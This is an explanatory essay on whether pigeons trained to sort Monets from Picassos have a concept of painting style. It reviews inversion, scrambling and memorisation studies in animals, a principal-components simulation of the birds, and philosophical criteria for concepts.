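An animal that fails to recognise something upside down may still have a concept of it, since people have a concept of a face and yet are much worse at recognising faces upside down. *Why Faces Are and Are Not Special* (Diamond and Carey, 1986) describes experiments by the psychologist Robert Yin in which people looked at a series of photographs and later picked out the ones they had seen. When the pictures were upside down, people did more than 25 percentage points worse with faces, and between 2 and 10 points worse with houses, aeroplanes, bridges, costumes and stick figures.

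Diamond and Carey ran the same kind of test with landscapes, a useful comparison for Monet. Sixteen students studied faces and New England scenes for three seconds each. When the pictures were upside down, their accuracy fell from 90% to 71% on faces and from 88% to 79% on landscapes. The researchers noticed that reversed shading sometimes made an inverted scene hard to interpret, particularly if it contained water. Since people lost 9 points on landscapes, a moderate loss in pigeons would not suggest that they see paintings less well than people do.

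The researchers then looked for people who knew another class of things as well as everyone knows faces. They found sixteen dog experts, most of them show judges, who had worked with dogs for 31 years on average. When shown Irish setters and cocker spaniels, the experts got 81% right with upright pictures and 59% with inverted ones, a drop as large as the usual one for faces. Inversion did not affect students who knew little about dogs. One group scored 79% upright and 81% inverted, and another, which had to remember as many dogs at a time as the experts did, scored 73% and 71%. An earlier experiment, in which few of the dogs belonged to the experts' own breeds, had produced only a weak effect.

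Members of some classes have the same parts in the same arrangement, as all faces have two eyes above a nose. Diamond and Carey think that experts recognise individuals in such a class by small differences in the spacing and proportions of these parts. Inversion makes those differences hard to see. Diamond and Carey suppose that the students relied on isolated details, such as a tuft of hair or the angle of a leg, which are as easy to find upside down. In a further experiment, people were asked whether a picture contained a named detail, such as a moustache or a chimney. Inversion slowed them equally for faces, landscapes and houses, so trouble seeing the parts probably doesn't explain why inverted faces are especially hard to recognise.

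In the dog experiment, people with deep knowledge failed when the pictures were turned upside down, while people using simple cues still succeeded. The Monet birds' failure on inverted pictures therefore doesn't prove that they were using simple cues. It doesn't show that they had become experts either, since the invented brightness bird fails in the same way with no knowledge at all.

The human experiments differ from the pigeon one in two respects. They tested whether people remembered an individual, whereas the pigeons had to assign a picture to a class, and people rarely have trouble seeing that an inverted face is a face. People also studied the inverted pictures upside down, so the orientation didn't change between study and test, whereas the pigeons learned upright paintings and saw inverted ones later. A closer equivalent would be to train some pigeons on upside-down Monets and Picassos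 from the start. A bird that relied on brightness should learn these as quickly as upright ones, because −40 is as far from 0 as +40 is. If recognisable objects normally help, the birds should learn more slowly.

### What pigeons know about the right way up

The object explanation works only if inversion matters to a pigeon. In *Picture Perception in Monkeys and Pigeons*, Jitsumori and Matsuzawa (1991) trained pigeons to tell upright pictures of people from inverted ones. They cut the pictures out of books and magazines and photographed them on a white background. Upright pictures were S+, and the same pictures rotated 180 degrees were S−. A given picture could be upright in one session and inverted in another, so a bird could not succeed just by remembering who was in it. All four pigeons learned the task in about fifteen sessions on average, with some help from earlier training on a similar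 task. They then sorted new pictures of people almost perfectly, including people seen from behind.

If the birds had learned something like "peck when things are the right way up", they should have managed other objects too. Mostly they didn't. One pigeon's pecks per minute show how the difference shrank as the pictures became less like the training set:

| Test pictures | Upright | Inverted |
|---|---|---|
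| New people, from the front | 148 | 9 |
| Silhouettes of people | 142 | 65 |
| Birds | 142 | 84 |
| Man-made objects | 118 | 100 |

Three of the four pigeons showed some transfer to pictures of monkeys, birds or both, but it was always far from complete. None showed any transfer to man-made objects such as cars and chairs. The failures came mainly from pecking too much at inverted pictures. The pigeons also failed with faces that filled the frame, though they did fairly well with small, distant ones. Jitsumori and Matsuzawa conclude that the birds had learned some concrete features specific to people. They also think it quite possible that the birds had memorised all 140 pictures in both positions, and that new people looked enough like the old ones for the birds to respond correctly.

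Two of the four monkeys in the same study carried the task over to most of the animal pictures, so they seem much more likely to have been responding to the orientation of the thing depicted. Those two had previously learned to sort pictures by category and the others had not, so Jitsumori and Matsuzawa declined to conclude that pigeons lack the ability. The pigeons' scores show that a bird can be very sensitive to whether a figure is upside down without understanding "upside down" in general. Even a difference in brightness might have helped them, if the people in the pictures tended to wear darker clothes below the waist.

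Other animals have more trouble with some inverted pictures than with others. According to *The Evolution of Holistic Processing of Faces*, two early studies found that squirrel monkeys and rhesus macaques did worse with inverted faces but not with inverted outdoor scenes, which are closer to what Monet painted. In *Comparing the face inversion effect in crows and humans*, one of the two carrion crows, Hugo, lost about 4 percentage points on inverted crow faces, 4 on human faces, 5 on fish and 9 on house interiors. A crow has much more reason to recognise other crows than house interiors, so the size of Hugo's loss doesn't seem to depend on how important the subject is to him. Rooms have a fairly constant layout, with floors below and ceilings above. One crow's scores can't settle anything about pigeons, but they are at least as consistent with the bird using layout as with it recognising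 objects.

### Shuffled pictures

Experimenters can also cut a picture into square tiles and shuffle them. This keeps the detail inside each tile but breaks up larger objects and any overall arrangement, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Scrambling is therefore a harsher test than inversion, and a bird that passes it can't depend on those objects or that arrangement.

In *The role of item- and category-specific information in the discrimination of people*, Aust and Huber (2001) tested pigeons that had learned to tell pictures with people in them from pictures without, using pictures scrambled to varying degrees. According to Goto and colleagues, the birds became less accurate but could still tell the two kinds apart to some extent, so both the parts and their arrangement mattered. Yamazaki and colleagues (2007) describe a similar pattern in Watanabe's work, where pigeons sorted cartoons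 by local features but did worse when photographs of real people were scrambled.

Goto and colleagues compared the effects of scrambling cat and dog faces with those of turning them into mosaics, which keep the broad arrangement but lose the detail. The mildest mosaic had almost no effect on the pigeons, and coarser ones did gradually more harm. Shuffling a face cut into just sixteen pieces disrupted the birds badly, but they still did better than chance with 144 pieces and failed only at 256. Either broad arrangement or fine detail was enough for some success, so neither was necessary. In the inversion test, then, a bird can lose one useful cue entirely and still perform above chance using the others. Scrambling did not hurt people's performance on the same pictures more than mosaics did, and if anything, mosaics hurt it more.

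Photographs are hard to alter one property at a time, which Cook, Wright and Drachman (2013) consider a major limitation of this research. In their paper on how pigeons categorise chimeras, or composite animals, they describe Aust and Huber's series of experiments as the most thorough of its kind. The series included inverted pictures, grey pictures and pictures with parts removed, and the complexity of the results impressed them.

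An inversion test can also miss a cue. Many four-legged animals hold their bodies level, while many birds stand more upright. A pigeon could tell pictures of mammals from pictures of birds by the main axis of the body and still pass the test, because a half turn doesn't change whether that axis is level or upright. A quarter turn would expose the cue. Passing an inversion test therefore doesn't prove that a pigeon recognises animals, just as failing one doesn't prove that it can't.

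*Discrimination of painting style and quality* (Watanabe, 2011) reports the scrambling experiment closest to the Monet and Picasso work. Some pigeons learned to tell Japanese paintings from Western impressionist ones using the originals, and others using scrambled versions. Each group could then sort the type of image the other had trained on. In a second experiment, with "good" and "bad" paintings by children, the birds transferred poorly between originals and scrambled versions in both directions. Watanabe concludes that pigeons use local details to judge style and mostly the overall arrangement to judge quality, changing cues to suit the task.

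That result doesn't fit well with the 1995 explanation or the brightness explanation. If the birds had learned Monet's style from local details, as they apparently did with the Japanese and impressionist paintings, turning a Monet upside down should have had little effect on their performance, because it leaves the picture far more intact than shuffling does. Perhaps the inverted Monets put the birds off. Or perhaps the ten Monets and ten Picassos happened to differ in arrangement, such as where the bright parts were, and the birds learned that difference. The simplest test would be to show scrambled Monets to birds that had just had trouble with inverted ones.

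## Memorised pictures and simple statistics as rival explanations

A pigeon can sort paintings correctly without noticing anything about Monet's style. It may have memorised the training pictures one at a time, or it may have found some crude difference between the Monets and the Picassos. Memory of the training pictures can't by itself explain correct choices with new paintings, but a crude difference can, if the new paintings differ in the same way. The two explanations therefore need different tests.

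### Learning the pictures one by one

Pigeons can memorise far more pictures than the twenty paintings they had to learn in the 1995 Monet and Picasso experiment. In 1984 William Vaughan and Sharon Greene reported that pigeons had learned to tell 160 rewarded slides from 160 unrewarded ones, although the slides had been assigned to the two groups at random. The birds still remembered them after two years without seeing them. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), in *Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, cite later work reporting that pigeons can memorise more than 1,800 images.

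Experimenters can use a pseudo-category like Vaughan and Greene's to test how well birds can do by memory alone. Suppose there are 40 photographs, 20 with trees and 20 without. One group of birds gets food for pecking at the tree photographs. A second group gets food for pecking at a random half of the same 40, so trees appear about equally often in the rewarded and unrewarded halves. If the birds only memorise, both groups should need the same amount of training. If the tree group learns faster, its rewarded pictures must resemble one another in some way that helps, because the shuffle removed only that resemblance.

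The resemblance could still be a matter of fine texture rather than trees. A random sort of a few pictures may also contain a cue by accident, for instance if most of the bright ones happen to land on the S+ side, so it is safer to use several different shuffles. In 1995, both birds trained on a mixture of Monets and Picassos learned it, but two birds are too few for a comparison of learning speeds. (Researchers who train probes on networks run a similar check with random labels, under the name of control tasks.)

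Watanabe used a pseudo-category with mice because he suspected that all of one artist's paintings might look the same to them. Each mouse received morphine before spending 40 minutes in a compartment with one set of paintings, and salt water before spending the same time with another set. Both sets mixed Picassos and Renoirs. When the twelve mice could later move about freely, they stayed longer with the paintings that had accompanied the morphine, so they could evidently tell some paintings by the same artist apart. How much they had to remember is unclear, because Watanabe describes the sets in one place as five paintings by each artist and in another as one by each.

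### Pigeons that learned breast tissue but not breast masses

Levenson and colleagues trained pigeons on medical images and got a clear success and a clear failure with nearly the same method. A bird pecked at an image and then chose between a blue and a yellow button, one for benign and one for malignant. In the transfer tests, the birds got food for either choice, so they couldn't learn the right answers to the new images from the rewards.

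Four pigeons learned to classify microscope images of breast tissue, starting with a set of 24 images. Their accuracy rose from chance to 85% in 15 days. On the first day of testing, they did practically as well with new images as with old ones, so they had learned something that the two sets had in common.

Another four birds had to classify masses in mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast. Radiologists score only about 80% on these images. Each bird trained on ten benign and ten malignant masses. After 80 days, two birds had reached about 80% and the other two about 60%. One of the four never did reliably better than chance. With new masses, the four averaged 50% on the first day and 44% over the next four days, while their scores on the old ones stayed above 70%.

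| Images | Seen in training | New |
|---|---|---|
| Breast tissue, full colour | 87% | 85% |
| Breast tissue, one hue and evened brightness | about 85% | 70% |
| Mammograms with or without specks of calcium | 83% | 69% |
| Mammograms with masses | 71% | 50% |

Levenson and colleagues conclude that the birds had memorised the masses. That is the most likely explanation, and the slow learning supports it. But with only ten images of each kind, the two kinds could also have differed by accident in the training images and not in the new ones. A bird relying on that difference would also have dropped to 50%. The birds saw every image turned and flipped in six ways, so a cue in one corner would have been nearly useless, but a difference in overall texture would still have worked. Training other birds on the same twenty masses, sorted at random into two groups, would help to decide between the two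 explanations. If the first birds had only memorised, the new ones should learn just as fast.

For the single-hue tissue images, the experimenters removed the differences in colour and adjusted brightness and contrast by hand until the benign and malignant images roughly matched. The four birds that trained on these images reached the same 85% in training as the birds that saw full colour, but did 15 points worse on new images. The two groups had therefore learned different things, despite their equal training scores. Perhaps the birds without colour made up for the missing cue by remembering more of the individual images.

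### Backgrounds and red patches

A cue can be accidental even when it works for hundreds of pictures. In 1983, Greene repeated the original experiment on photographs of people with slight changes. According to Troje and colleagues' summary of her results, the presence of a person did not explain the birds' choices, and the birds had memorised features of individual slides, mainly in the background.

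A bird that memorises slides can easily come to rely on accidental cues, because it need only remember part of each slide, and the background is often the largest part. Experimenters can check for this by photographing the same scene with and without a person. A bird that relies on the scene will treat the two photographs alike. Greene's finding doesn't explain the 1976 birds' success with new pictures of trees and water. Remembered backgrounds couldn't have helped them there, although a type of background that appeared with trees in both old and new pictures could have.

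Bovet and Vauclair (2000), in *Picture recognition in animals and humans*, describe an experiment in which pigeons learned to tell upright slides of people in natural scenes from upside-down ones, and could do the same with new slides. Both the figure and the scenery influenced their choices, but when one was upright and the other inverted, the birds relied mainly on the scenery. Since a Monet landscape is nearly all scenery, this result makes it a little more plausible that the pigeons in the 1995 study had trouble with inverted Monets because of the layout rather than any particular object.

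Monkeys can also rely on accidental cues. In 1988, Michael D'Amato and Paul Van Sant published a study of monkeys that had learned to sort slides with a person from slides without one. According to Bovet and Vauclair, the monkeys were using patches of red, which have nothing to do with being a person. An animal that does this will do well as long as the people in the slides show more red than everything else does. You can detect the habit from its errors, since it should accept a slide of red fruit and reject a person with no red on them. The percentage correct isn't enough to detect it, because an animal that overlooks small, distant people might get the same score.

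The pigeons that classified breast tissue made similarly informative errors. Of the benign images, they had the most trouble with one that was densely packed with cells, as cancerous tissue often is. One of the difficult malignant images had few cells and a lot of the pink tissue more typical of benign images. Both mistakes suggest that the birds relied heavily on general density and colour. Pathologists use those cues too, but they can also recognise when crowded tissue has a normal structure.

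### A simulated pigeon, step by step

To test whether simple statistics of this kind are enough to tell Monet from Picasso, Vokey and Tangen built simulated pigeons that could use nothing else, and presented them in a 2001 conference poster. They scanned the ten Monets and ten Picassos of Set A from art books and cropped each to 125 pixels wide and 175 high.

No animal sees a picture the same way twice. To imitate this, the computer cut a random square of 100 by 100 pixels out of the painting each time a simulated pigeon saw it. A painting contains 26 × 76 = 1,976 such squares. Any two of them share at least three quarters of their columns but may share only a quarter of their rows, so one square might be mostly sky and another mostly water. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so a square becomes a vector, or list, of 100 × 100 × 3 = 30,000 numbers. There were 20 simulated pigeons,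 half with Monet as S+ and half with Picasso. Each bird saw every painting ten times and so collected 200 vectors.

The computer then calculated the principal components of those 200 vectors. Each component is itself a pattern of 30,000 numbers. The first is the single pattern that best reproduces the 200 squares when its amount can vary from square to square. The second best reproduces what remains, and so on, up to 200 components. Vokey and Tangen seem to have used the raw pixel values without subtracting the average picture. If so, the first component roughly measures overall brightness.

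A square can now be described by how much of each component it contains. These amounts are its projections:

P = Uᵀx

Here x is the vector of 30,000 pixel values, and U is a table with one column for each of the first m components. Uᵀ is the same table with the components as rows. To get one projection, the computer multiplies each pixel value by the matching number in the component and adds up the 30,000 products. With m = 8, eight numbers replace the 30,000. Multiplying U by those eight numbers, x̂ = UP, gives the best approximation of the square that eight components allow.

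In an invented four-pixel picture, the top two pixels have the value 8 and the bottom two the value 2. One component, (½, ½, ½, ½), measures overall brightness, and another, (½, ½, −½, −½), measures how much brighter the top is than the bottom. The picture's projections onto these components are 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10 and 4 + 4 − 1 − 1 = 6. Turning the picture upside down leaves the first at 10 but changes the second to −6. A classifier that puts a lot of weight on the second component will therefore have trouble with inverted pictures, for the same reason as the invented brightness bird.

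The last step was to connect the projections to the painters with a linear classifier. It multiplies each projection by a weight, adds up the results and answers "Monet" or "Picasso" according to which side of a threshold the total falls on:

total = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + … + wₘPₘ

The learning rule adjusts the weights in proportion to the error until the totals match the right answers as closely as possible. Vokey and Tangen then froze the weights and tested each simulated pigeon on squares left out of its training.

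With all 200 components, a classifier like this can fit the 200 training samples perfectly, even with random labels, so it could learn a pseudo-category. With only a few components, it can memorise much less. This matters because accuracy on new squares from the training paintings rose with the first few components and levelled off at about eight. A classifier that worked directly on the pixel values beat chance but did substantially worse. Vokey and Tangen conclude that the pictures must first be broken down into components, but their comparison shows only that doing so helps a great deal.

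### What the simulated pigeons got right

Vokey and Tangen put their simulated pigeons through the same tests as the real ones, and report that the results matched throughout.

| Test | Real pigeons | Simulated pigeons |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Still told the painters apart | Same |
| Blur | Still told the painters apart | Same |
| Left-right reversal | Some loss | Some loss |
| Upside down | Larger loss, apparently only for Monets | Loss, with no separate result for each painter |
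| New Monets and Picassos | Mostly chose as trained | Mostly chose as trained |
| Cézanne and Braque | Treated Cézanne like Monet and Braque like Picasso | Same |

The match does not include the best-known result of 1995, that performance fell only on Monets. The graph for the reversal tests has four lines, one for each combination of S+ painter and type of reversal. None of them shows performance on Monets and Picassos separately, because all four plot A′, a score that combines correct responses to S+ pictures with mistaken responses to S− pictures. Chance is 0.5 for A′, as it is for the pigeons' scores.

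A′ doesn't show which painter's inverted pictures were harder to classify. A simulated pigeon that got 60% of the inverted Monets and 90% of the inverted Picassos right would have an A′ of about 0.85, and so would one with those percentages swapped. Comparing the two groups of simulated pigeons doesn't help, because the score for a given set of answers is the same whichever painter is S+. So the simulation reproduced a general loss from inversion, but the poster doesn't show whether it reproduced the Monet-only loss.

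The loss may also have been too large. The reversal graph's scale starts at 0.4, which is below chance, whereas those of the other A′ graphs start at 0.5 or higher, so some simulated pigeons probably did no better than guessing, perhaps those with very few components.

The match is more impressive with new painters, because the classifier had learned from only ten paintings by each of two other artists and had no information about Cézanne or Braque. Again, the first eight or so components accounted for most of its performance. A weighted sum of about eight numbers can therefore sort impressionists from cubists well enough to look like a rough knowledge of art history.

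A weighted sum also does not require the pictures in a category to share a common element, such as Herrnstein and colleagues looked for by eye in their tree pictures. A high third projection can compensate for a low first one, and none of the components needs to correspond to anything a person could name. Trees might be harder to separate this way than paintings, and Vokey and Tangen did not test them.

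### Bees and mice

In *Honeybees can discriminate between Monet and Picasso paintings*, Wu, Moreno, Tangen and colleagues (2012) gave the task to honeybees, which have far smaller brains than pigeons. The bees chose between two small chambers, one under a Monet and one under a Picasso. The American Scholar's *What makes Hemingway Hemingway?* explains that they couldn't see or smell which chamber held the sugar water until they had flown in. NeuroDojo's *Bees don't know much about art, but they know what they like* (2012) reports that the bees chose each painter about half the time at first and were about 75% correct by the end, whether they had one pair of paintings to learn or five.

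The team controlled for low-level cues more carefully than the pigeon experimenters had. Wu and colleagues report that the bees did not rely on brightness, colour or spatial frequency (how coarse or fine a picture's detail is). Spatial frequency matters because Picasso's crisp edges give his paintings more fine detail than Monet's. The Apiarist adds that the paintings in each pair matched in brightness, so a bee could not just fly to the lighter one.

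These controls deal with how much brightness, colour or fine detail a picture contains, but not with where in the picture these appear. Two paintings can match in all three and still differ in arrangement, as a picture and its upside-down copy do. The simulated pigeons' components are patterns of arrangement, so a bee could pass every control and still use a simple statistical cue.

The bees' modest success with new paintings was uneven. According to NeuroDojo, they usually fell to near chance, but with a few new pairs they did about as well as in training, and those pairs may account for the whole effect. NeuroDojo takes these successes as a sign that the bees attended to more than simple properties, but they could equally well come from bees that relied on one simple cue. Such a bee would choose correctly whenever the cue happened to differ between the two new paintings in the same direction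 as in training, and would guess at the rest.

Watanabe's mice gave similarly uneven results. He checked that the paintings by each pair of artists gave off about the same amount of light, for instance 3.93 lux for the Renoirs and 3.83 for the Picassos, so the mice were not simply choosing the brighter compartment. In the morphine experiments, they reliably preferred the paintings they had seen after the drug. With new paintings by the same artist, the first group of 20 mice showed a preference that could easily have been chance, and a second group of 12 showed no clear preference. A third group of 14 stayed longer with the new paintings than it had before training, but the difference was only just reliable.

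The four mice that worked for milk on a touch screen did better. They averaged 74% correct in their first session with a second pair of Kandinsky and Mondrian paintings. Correct choices still earned milk during that session, so the figure may partly reflect new learning.

Bees and mice learned the training paintings well, but their learning transferred only modestly to new ones. Animals would show this pattern if they memorised the training pictures and also used a cue that works some of the time. Pigeons transferred more consistently, which suggests that they found better cues, or more of them.

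### What a successful model rules out

The simulated pigeons can sort Monets from Picassos using only a few hundred stored patterns and a list of weights. So success on the 1995 tests does not require a concept of either painter's style, at least if having one involves more than sorting correctly. Someone who accepts Keller and Schoenfeld's definition could reply that the model does have a concept, since it generalises within each class and discriminates between them. But then the pigeons' success would not be evidence of anything special about their minds.

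The simulation does not show that pigeons do what the model does, and Vokey and Tangen say only that the basis for judging style may be quite simple. The model matches the real birds mostly in the direction of the results, such as "still above chance" or "worse than before", and many different mechanisms would get the directions right. The invented bird that sees only top-to-bottom brightness also gets several of them right. The simulation did not predict how fast pigeons learn either, because Vokey and Tangen chose ten showings of each painting to fall roughly midway between the fastest and slowest real birds.

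More classes would make some shortcuts fail, but a linear classifier could still handle four classes by computing a total for each, with separate weights, and choosing the highest. The monkeys in *Perceptual category learning of photographic and painterly stimuli* sorted paintings into four classes from small segments of each canvas. One would have to run a linear classifier on the same task to find out whether it does as well.

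Scrambled pictures would be a harder test of the model. Its components assign a number to every position in the square, and the first few will mostly be broad patterns of light and dark. Cutting a painting into tiles and shuffling them should destroy those patterns, so the model should no longer classify the paintings accurately. Watanabe trained pigeons to tell Japanese paintings from impressionist ones, and they could still do so when he scrambled the pictures. If the model failed on the same pictures, those pigeons, at least, were using something else, most likely small details of texture and brushwork.

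Errors on individual paintings would be even stronger evidence. A model that works as pigeons do should have difficulty with the same Monets and mistake the same ones for Picassos. Two different mechanisms could easily produce the same drop in accuracy when paintings are inverted, but they would be unlikely to misclassify the same three paintings out of twenty. Vokey and Tangen report only averages, so the comparison would need each real bird's pecks at each painting and a simulated pigeon trained on the same set.

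## What a concept requires beyond telling things apart

If a comparison of errors showed that real pigeons misclassify the same paintings as the simulated ones, it would explain much of how the birds sort Monets from Picassos, but it wouldn't settle whether they have a concept. Some psychologists require only the right pattern of behaviour, while some philosophers think that no animal without language could have a concept. The 1995 experimenters tested their birds against only the least demanding of the proposed requirements, so assessing the others means turning to experiments on other pigeons or to arguments.

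### Treating different things alike

The least demanding definition of a concept is Keller and Schoenfeld's, which requires generalisation within classes and discrimination between them. *Conceptualization in pigeons* explains that conceptual behaviour in this sense need not be verbal or uniquely human. The pigeons in the 1995 study meet this definition, as do the simulated pigeons and, less reliably, the bees.

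Generalisation has to mean treating things alike despite seeing that they differ. A bird with very poor eyesight might peck at every Monet because they all look the same to it, and few people would call that a concept. Urcuioli's *Categorization & Acquired Equivalence* describes a 1988 experiment that addresses this problem. Pigeons saw only cats and flowers but had four keys to choose from. One key was correct for some of the flowers and a second for the rest, and the experimenters split the cats between the other two keys in the same way. The birds learned the task, so they could tell some flowers from others. Yet when they chose the wrong key for a flower, it was most often the key for the other flowers. The two birds that learned a mixed class of Monets and Picassos in 1995 must also have told some Monets apart, so poor eyesight is unlikely to explain the main result.

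Pigeons also need several examples before they respond to a class as a whole. Urcuioli reports that birds trained on one picture from each class did no better than chance with new pictures, while birds trained on twelve from each were very accurate. He thinks the birds trained on twelve had learned that the differences among members don't matter. But twelve pictures also cover more of the ways a flower can look, so a new flower is more likely to resemble one of them.

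### When a lesson spreads to the rest of the class

In 1984 the psychologist Stephen Lea proposed a stricter test, in which the experimenter teaches an animal something new about a few members of a class and checks whether it applies the lesson to the others. *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals* gives the example of a child who has learned from experience that dogs are friendly. If an adult then says that some dogs bite, one hopes that the child will be careful with the next strange dog. Herrnstein had come to a similar view by 1990, according to Jitsumori, Siemann and colleagues in *A New Approach to the Formation of Equivalence Classes in Pigeons*. He added that the lesson must spread further than the resemblance among the members can explain.

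This condition is hard to test with Monets. If an experimenter stopped rewarding pecks at three of the ten Monets, a bird would probably soon peck less at the other seven, but perhaps only because they look like the first three. The simulated pigeons would do the same, since any change in their weights affects their response to every painting with similar projections. An equivalence test works better with a class whose members don't especially resemble one another.

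William Vaughan made such a class in 1988. He divided 40 slides of trees arbitrarily into two sets and rewarded pigeons for pecking at one set but not the other. Once they had learned this, he switched which set was rewarded, and he repeated this reversal many times. A bird that had learned 40 separate answers would get each slide wrong after a reversal until it had seen that slide under the new rule. Vaughan's pigeons eventually needed to see only a few slides under the new rule before they changed their responses to the rest.

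The slides in a set had nothing in common except that they were rewarded or unrewarded together. A pigeon could in principle have linked every slide in a set to every other, but for a set of 20 slides it would have had to learn 190 pairs. It would be much simpler to link each slide to a single shared expectation, such as "these slides are rewarded today", and to update that expectation after the first few slides. The expectation would then represent the set in a way that doesn't depend on how its members look.

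Researchers dispute whether this counts as equivalence in the full sense. In mathematics, any division of slides into separate groups defines an equivalence relation, in which two slides are equivalent if they are in the same group. Every slide is equivalent to itself (reflexivity). If A is equivalent to B, then B is equivalent to A (symmetry), and if B is also equivalent to C, then so is A (transitivity). Vaughan relied on this idea of a partition, according to *Behavioral evidence for the use of functional categories*, a 2018 study of monkeys. The psychologist Murray Sidman instead required subjects to work out the relations for themselves. Someone who has learned to choose B when shown A, and C when shown B, should then choose A when shown B, and C when shown A, without further training. Jitsumori and colleagues report that people with language usually manage this and that pigeons generally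 don't. The results for monkeys and chimpanzees are mixed, and a sea lion did better than either. Steven Hayes titled a 1989 paper "Nonhumans have not yet shown stimulus equivalence".

Jitsumori and colleagues looked for something closer to transitivity using Vaughan's reversals. Four pigeons chose between patterns of small lights from two sets, one containing A1, B1, C1 and D1 and the other A2, B2, C2 and D2. The experimenters first trained the birds on the A and B patterns together, so that whenever A1 was rewarded, B1 was too, and repeatedly reversed which set was rewarded. They did the same with C and D, and later more briefly with A and C and with B and D. They never trained A and D together.

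In the test, a bird first learned that choosing A1 was currently rewarded and choosing A2 wasn't. The experimenters then mixed in some unrewarded choices between D1 and D2. On another day they reversed the rule for A and repeated the test. A bird that kept following the last rule it had learned for D would be right on one day and wrong on the other, averaging 50%. Two of the four pigeons chose correctly at least 75% of the time, both when trained on A and tested on D and when trained on D and tested on A.

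These were the same two birds that had learned to cope with reversals. In their last four reversals on each pair of patterns, they averaged between 76% and 88% correct in the first 80 trials after the rule changed. The other two birds averaged between 38% and 49%. But neither of the successful birds passed the test for C and D, even though the experimenters had trained those patterns together directly. Jitsumori and colleagues suspect that the training was insufficient, or that pigeons can't manage so many classes with this procedure.

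Resemblance seems to help pigeons form classes. In a related experiment by the same group, the patterns within each set looked alike, and all five pigeons formed the full classes. Four of the five then accepted a new pattern that looked unlike the others. One could test the Monet birds in a similar way. *Emergent categorization in the recognition of black and white paintings*, a 2021 study, used paintings by Botticelli, Monet and Picasso, along with abstract figures and printed words that stood for the painters. With pigeons, an experimenter might pair a plain triangle with a few of the Monets, then stop rewarding pecks at the triangle. If the birds also pecked less at the other Monets, resemblance to the triangle couldn't explain it.

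### Pigeons that failed and pigeons that passed

Bhatt and Wasserman concluded that pigeons also failed Lea's test with ordinary photographs. In *Secondary generalization and categorization in pigeons*, they trained birds to sort 48 pictures of cats, flowers, cars and chairs, then retrained them to give new responses to four of the pictures and tested them on the other 44. The birds' choices matched their original training better than the retraining. In another experiment, described in the abstract that Behaviorist Book Club reprints, experience with sorting pictures into real or arbitrary classes made no difference to how well pigeons learned a new sorting task.

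The failure is surprising, because the birds might have extended a new response from one cat to other cats by resemblance alone. But they had practised the old responses to all 44 test pictures, and pigeons have an excellent memory for pictures. Four new lessons may have been too few to override the old responses.

Three years later, Wasserman and two colleagues reported a success in *Non-Similarity-Based Conceptualization in Pigeons via Secondary or Mediated Generalization*. The pigeons first learned to give the same response to two classes that don't look alike, such as cars and chairs. They then learned a new response to only one of the classes. When tested on the other class, they gave the new response to it too. Urcuioli explains that this type of test rewards either of the new choices, so the birds can't learn the expected answer during the test. They also don't have to give up a practised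 answer, which may be why they succeeded here and failed in 1989.

Urcuioli ran similar tests with simpler pictures. His pigeons learned to peck vertical stripes after seeing either red or a circle, and horizontal stripes after seeing either green or a dot. They then learned to peck blue after red, and yellow after green. Urcuioli next tested them with the circle and the dot, rewarding some birds for the choices expected if the circle had become equivalent to red, and others for the opposite choices. If the birds had merely learned quickly during the test, both groups should have done equally well. Over the first 16 trials, the first group was generally well above chance and the second at or below it. The effect disappeared when birds learned the same pairings in separate phases, with red in one phase and the circle in another.

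A modest explanation for this goes back to the psychologist Clark Hull in 1939. A bird that sees red expects to peck vertical stripes. When it later learns to peck blue after red, it also learns to peck blue while expecting vertical stripes. The circle produces the same expectation, so the bird pecks blue after the circle too. Red and the circle have only their training in common, and Hull's mechanism doesn't require the bird to grasp that.

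Even so, the shared expectation goes beyond appearances. If a concept requires only that, some pigeons have formed one. Soto and Wasserman accept this, and describe the birds as forming a single representation that covers both classes. But the expectation may be no more than "peck the vertical stripes next".

The same problem would arise with the painting birds. Soto and Wasserman note that a shared reward can create equivalence, just as a shared response can. In 1995 all the S+ pictures led to hemp seed, so training alone might have tied them together. The best birds for an equivalence test would have been the two that learned a mixture of Monets and Picassos, because painting style couldn't explain any spread from one S+ picture to another. If they had passed, one could have credited them with a representation of the pictures that led to food, which would go beyond the pictures' appearances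 but wouldn't be a concept of anything about Monet.

### Recognising a Monet, and recognising it as a Monet

In *Concept Attribution in Nonhuman Animals* (1991), the philosopher Colin Allen and the zoologist Marc Hauser distinguish recognising an X from recognising something *as* an X. An animal can recognise Xs by any means that sorts them from other things, including a property that just happens to go with being an X. To recognise something as an X, the animal needs a representation of Xs that is separate from the features it uses to pick them out.

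Allen and Hauser use the example of the distributor, the part of a petrol engine that sends current to each spark plug in turn. One could teach a person to sort distributors from other engine parts by their shape, even if no single detail were common to all of them, but we wouldn't say this person had the concept of a distributor. Someone who knows what distributors do could accept one with an unfamiliar shape, and might reject a part that had the right shape but did something else. Allen and Hauser argue that Herrnstein's pigeons were like the person who goes by shape. They accept that pigeons might have concepts of trees or people, but deny that sorting photographs shows it.

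When a worker of one harvester ant species dies, its nestmates carry the body to the refuse pile because of a few chemicals it gives off as it decays, including oleic acid. They will also carry away a scrap of paper, or a living ant, that has been dabbed with oleic acid. In an ordinary nest, things that smell of oleic acid are dead ants, so the ants are good at picking out the dead. But Allen and Hauser think it unreasonable to say that the ants recognise their nestmates *as* dead, since only the smell guides them. People use many signs of death and can change their minds about those signs. For example, since the invention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, people no longer treat the lack of a pulse as conclusive.

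Allen and Hauser derive two tests from this. An animal with a concept should be able to use information from various sources in a range of situations. It should also be able to revise what it treats as evidence. For the first test, they imagine playing a recording of an infant vervet monkey's distress call to its mother soon after the infant has died. She would normally look towards the call. If she had seen a leopard carry the infant off and now ignored the call, then something she had seen would have changed her response to a sound. They admit that a lack of response is hard to interpret, because she may not have heard the call.

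What this would require of a pigeon looking at paintings depends on the concept. Being *by Monet* is a fact about a picture's history. A perfect forgery would look like a Monet without being one, and a pigeon in a test chamber has no way to learn about that difference. If this is the concept, the birds were in the same position as the person sorting engine parts. Monet's *style*, though, is largely how his pictures look. Allen and Hauser set aside concepts such as red and square because they are so close to perception, and a painting style might belong with these. If so, their criterion would be too strict for the more modest claim that the birds had a concept of Monet's style, and the dispute would again be about which visible properties the birds used.

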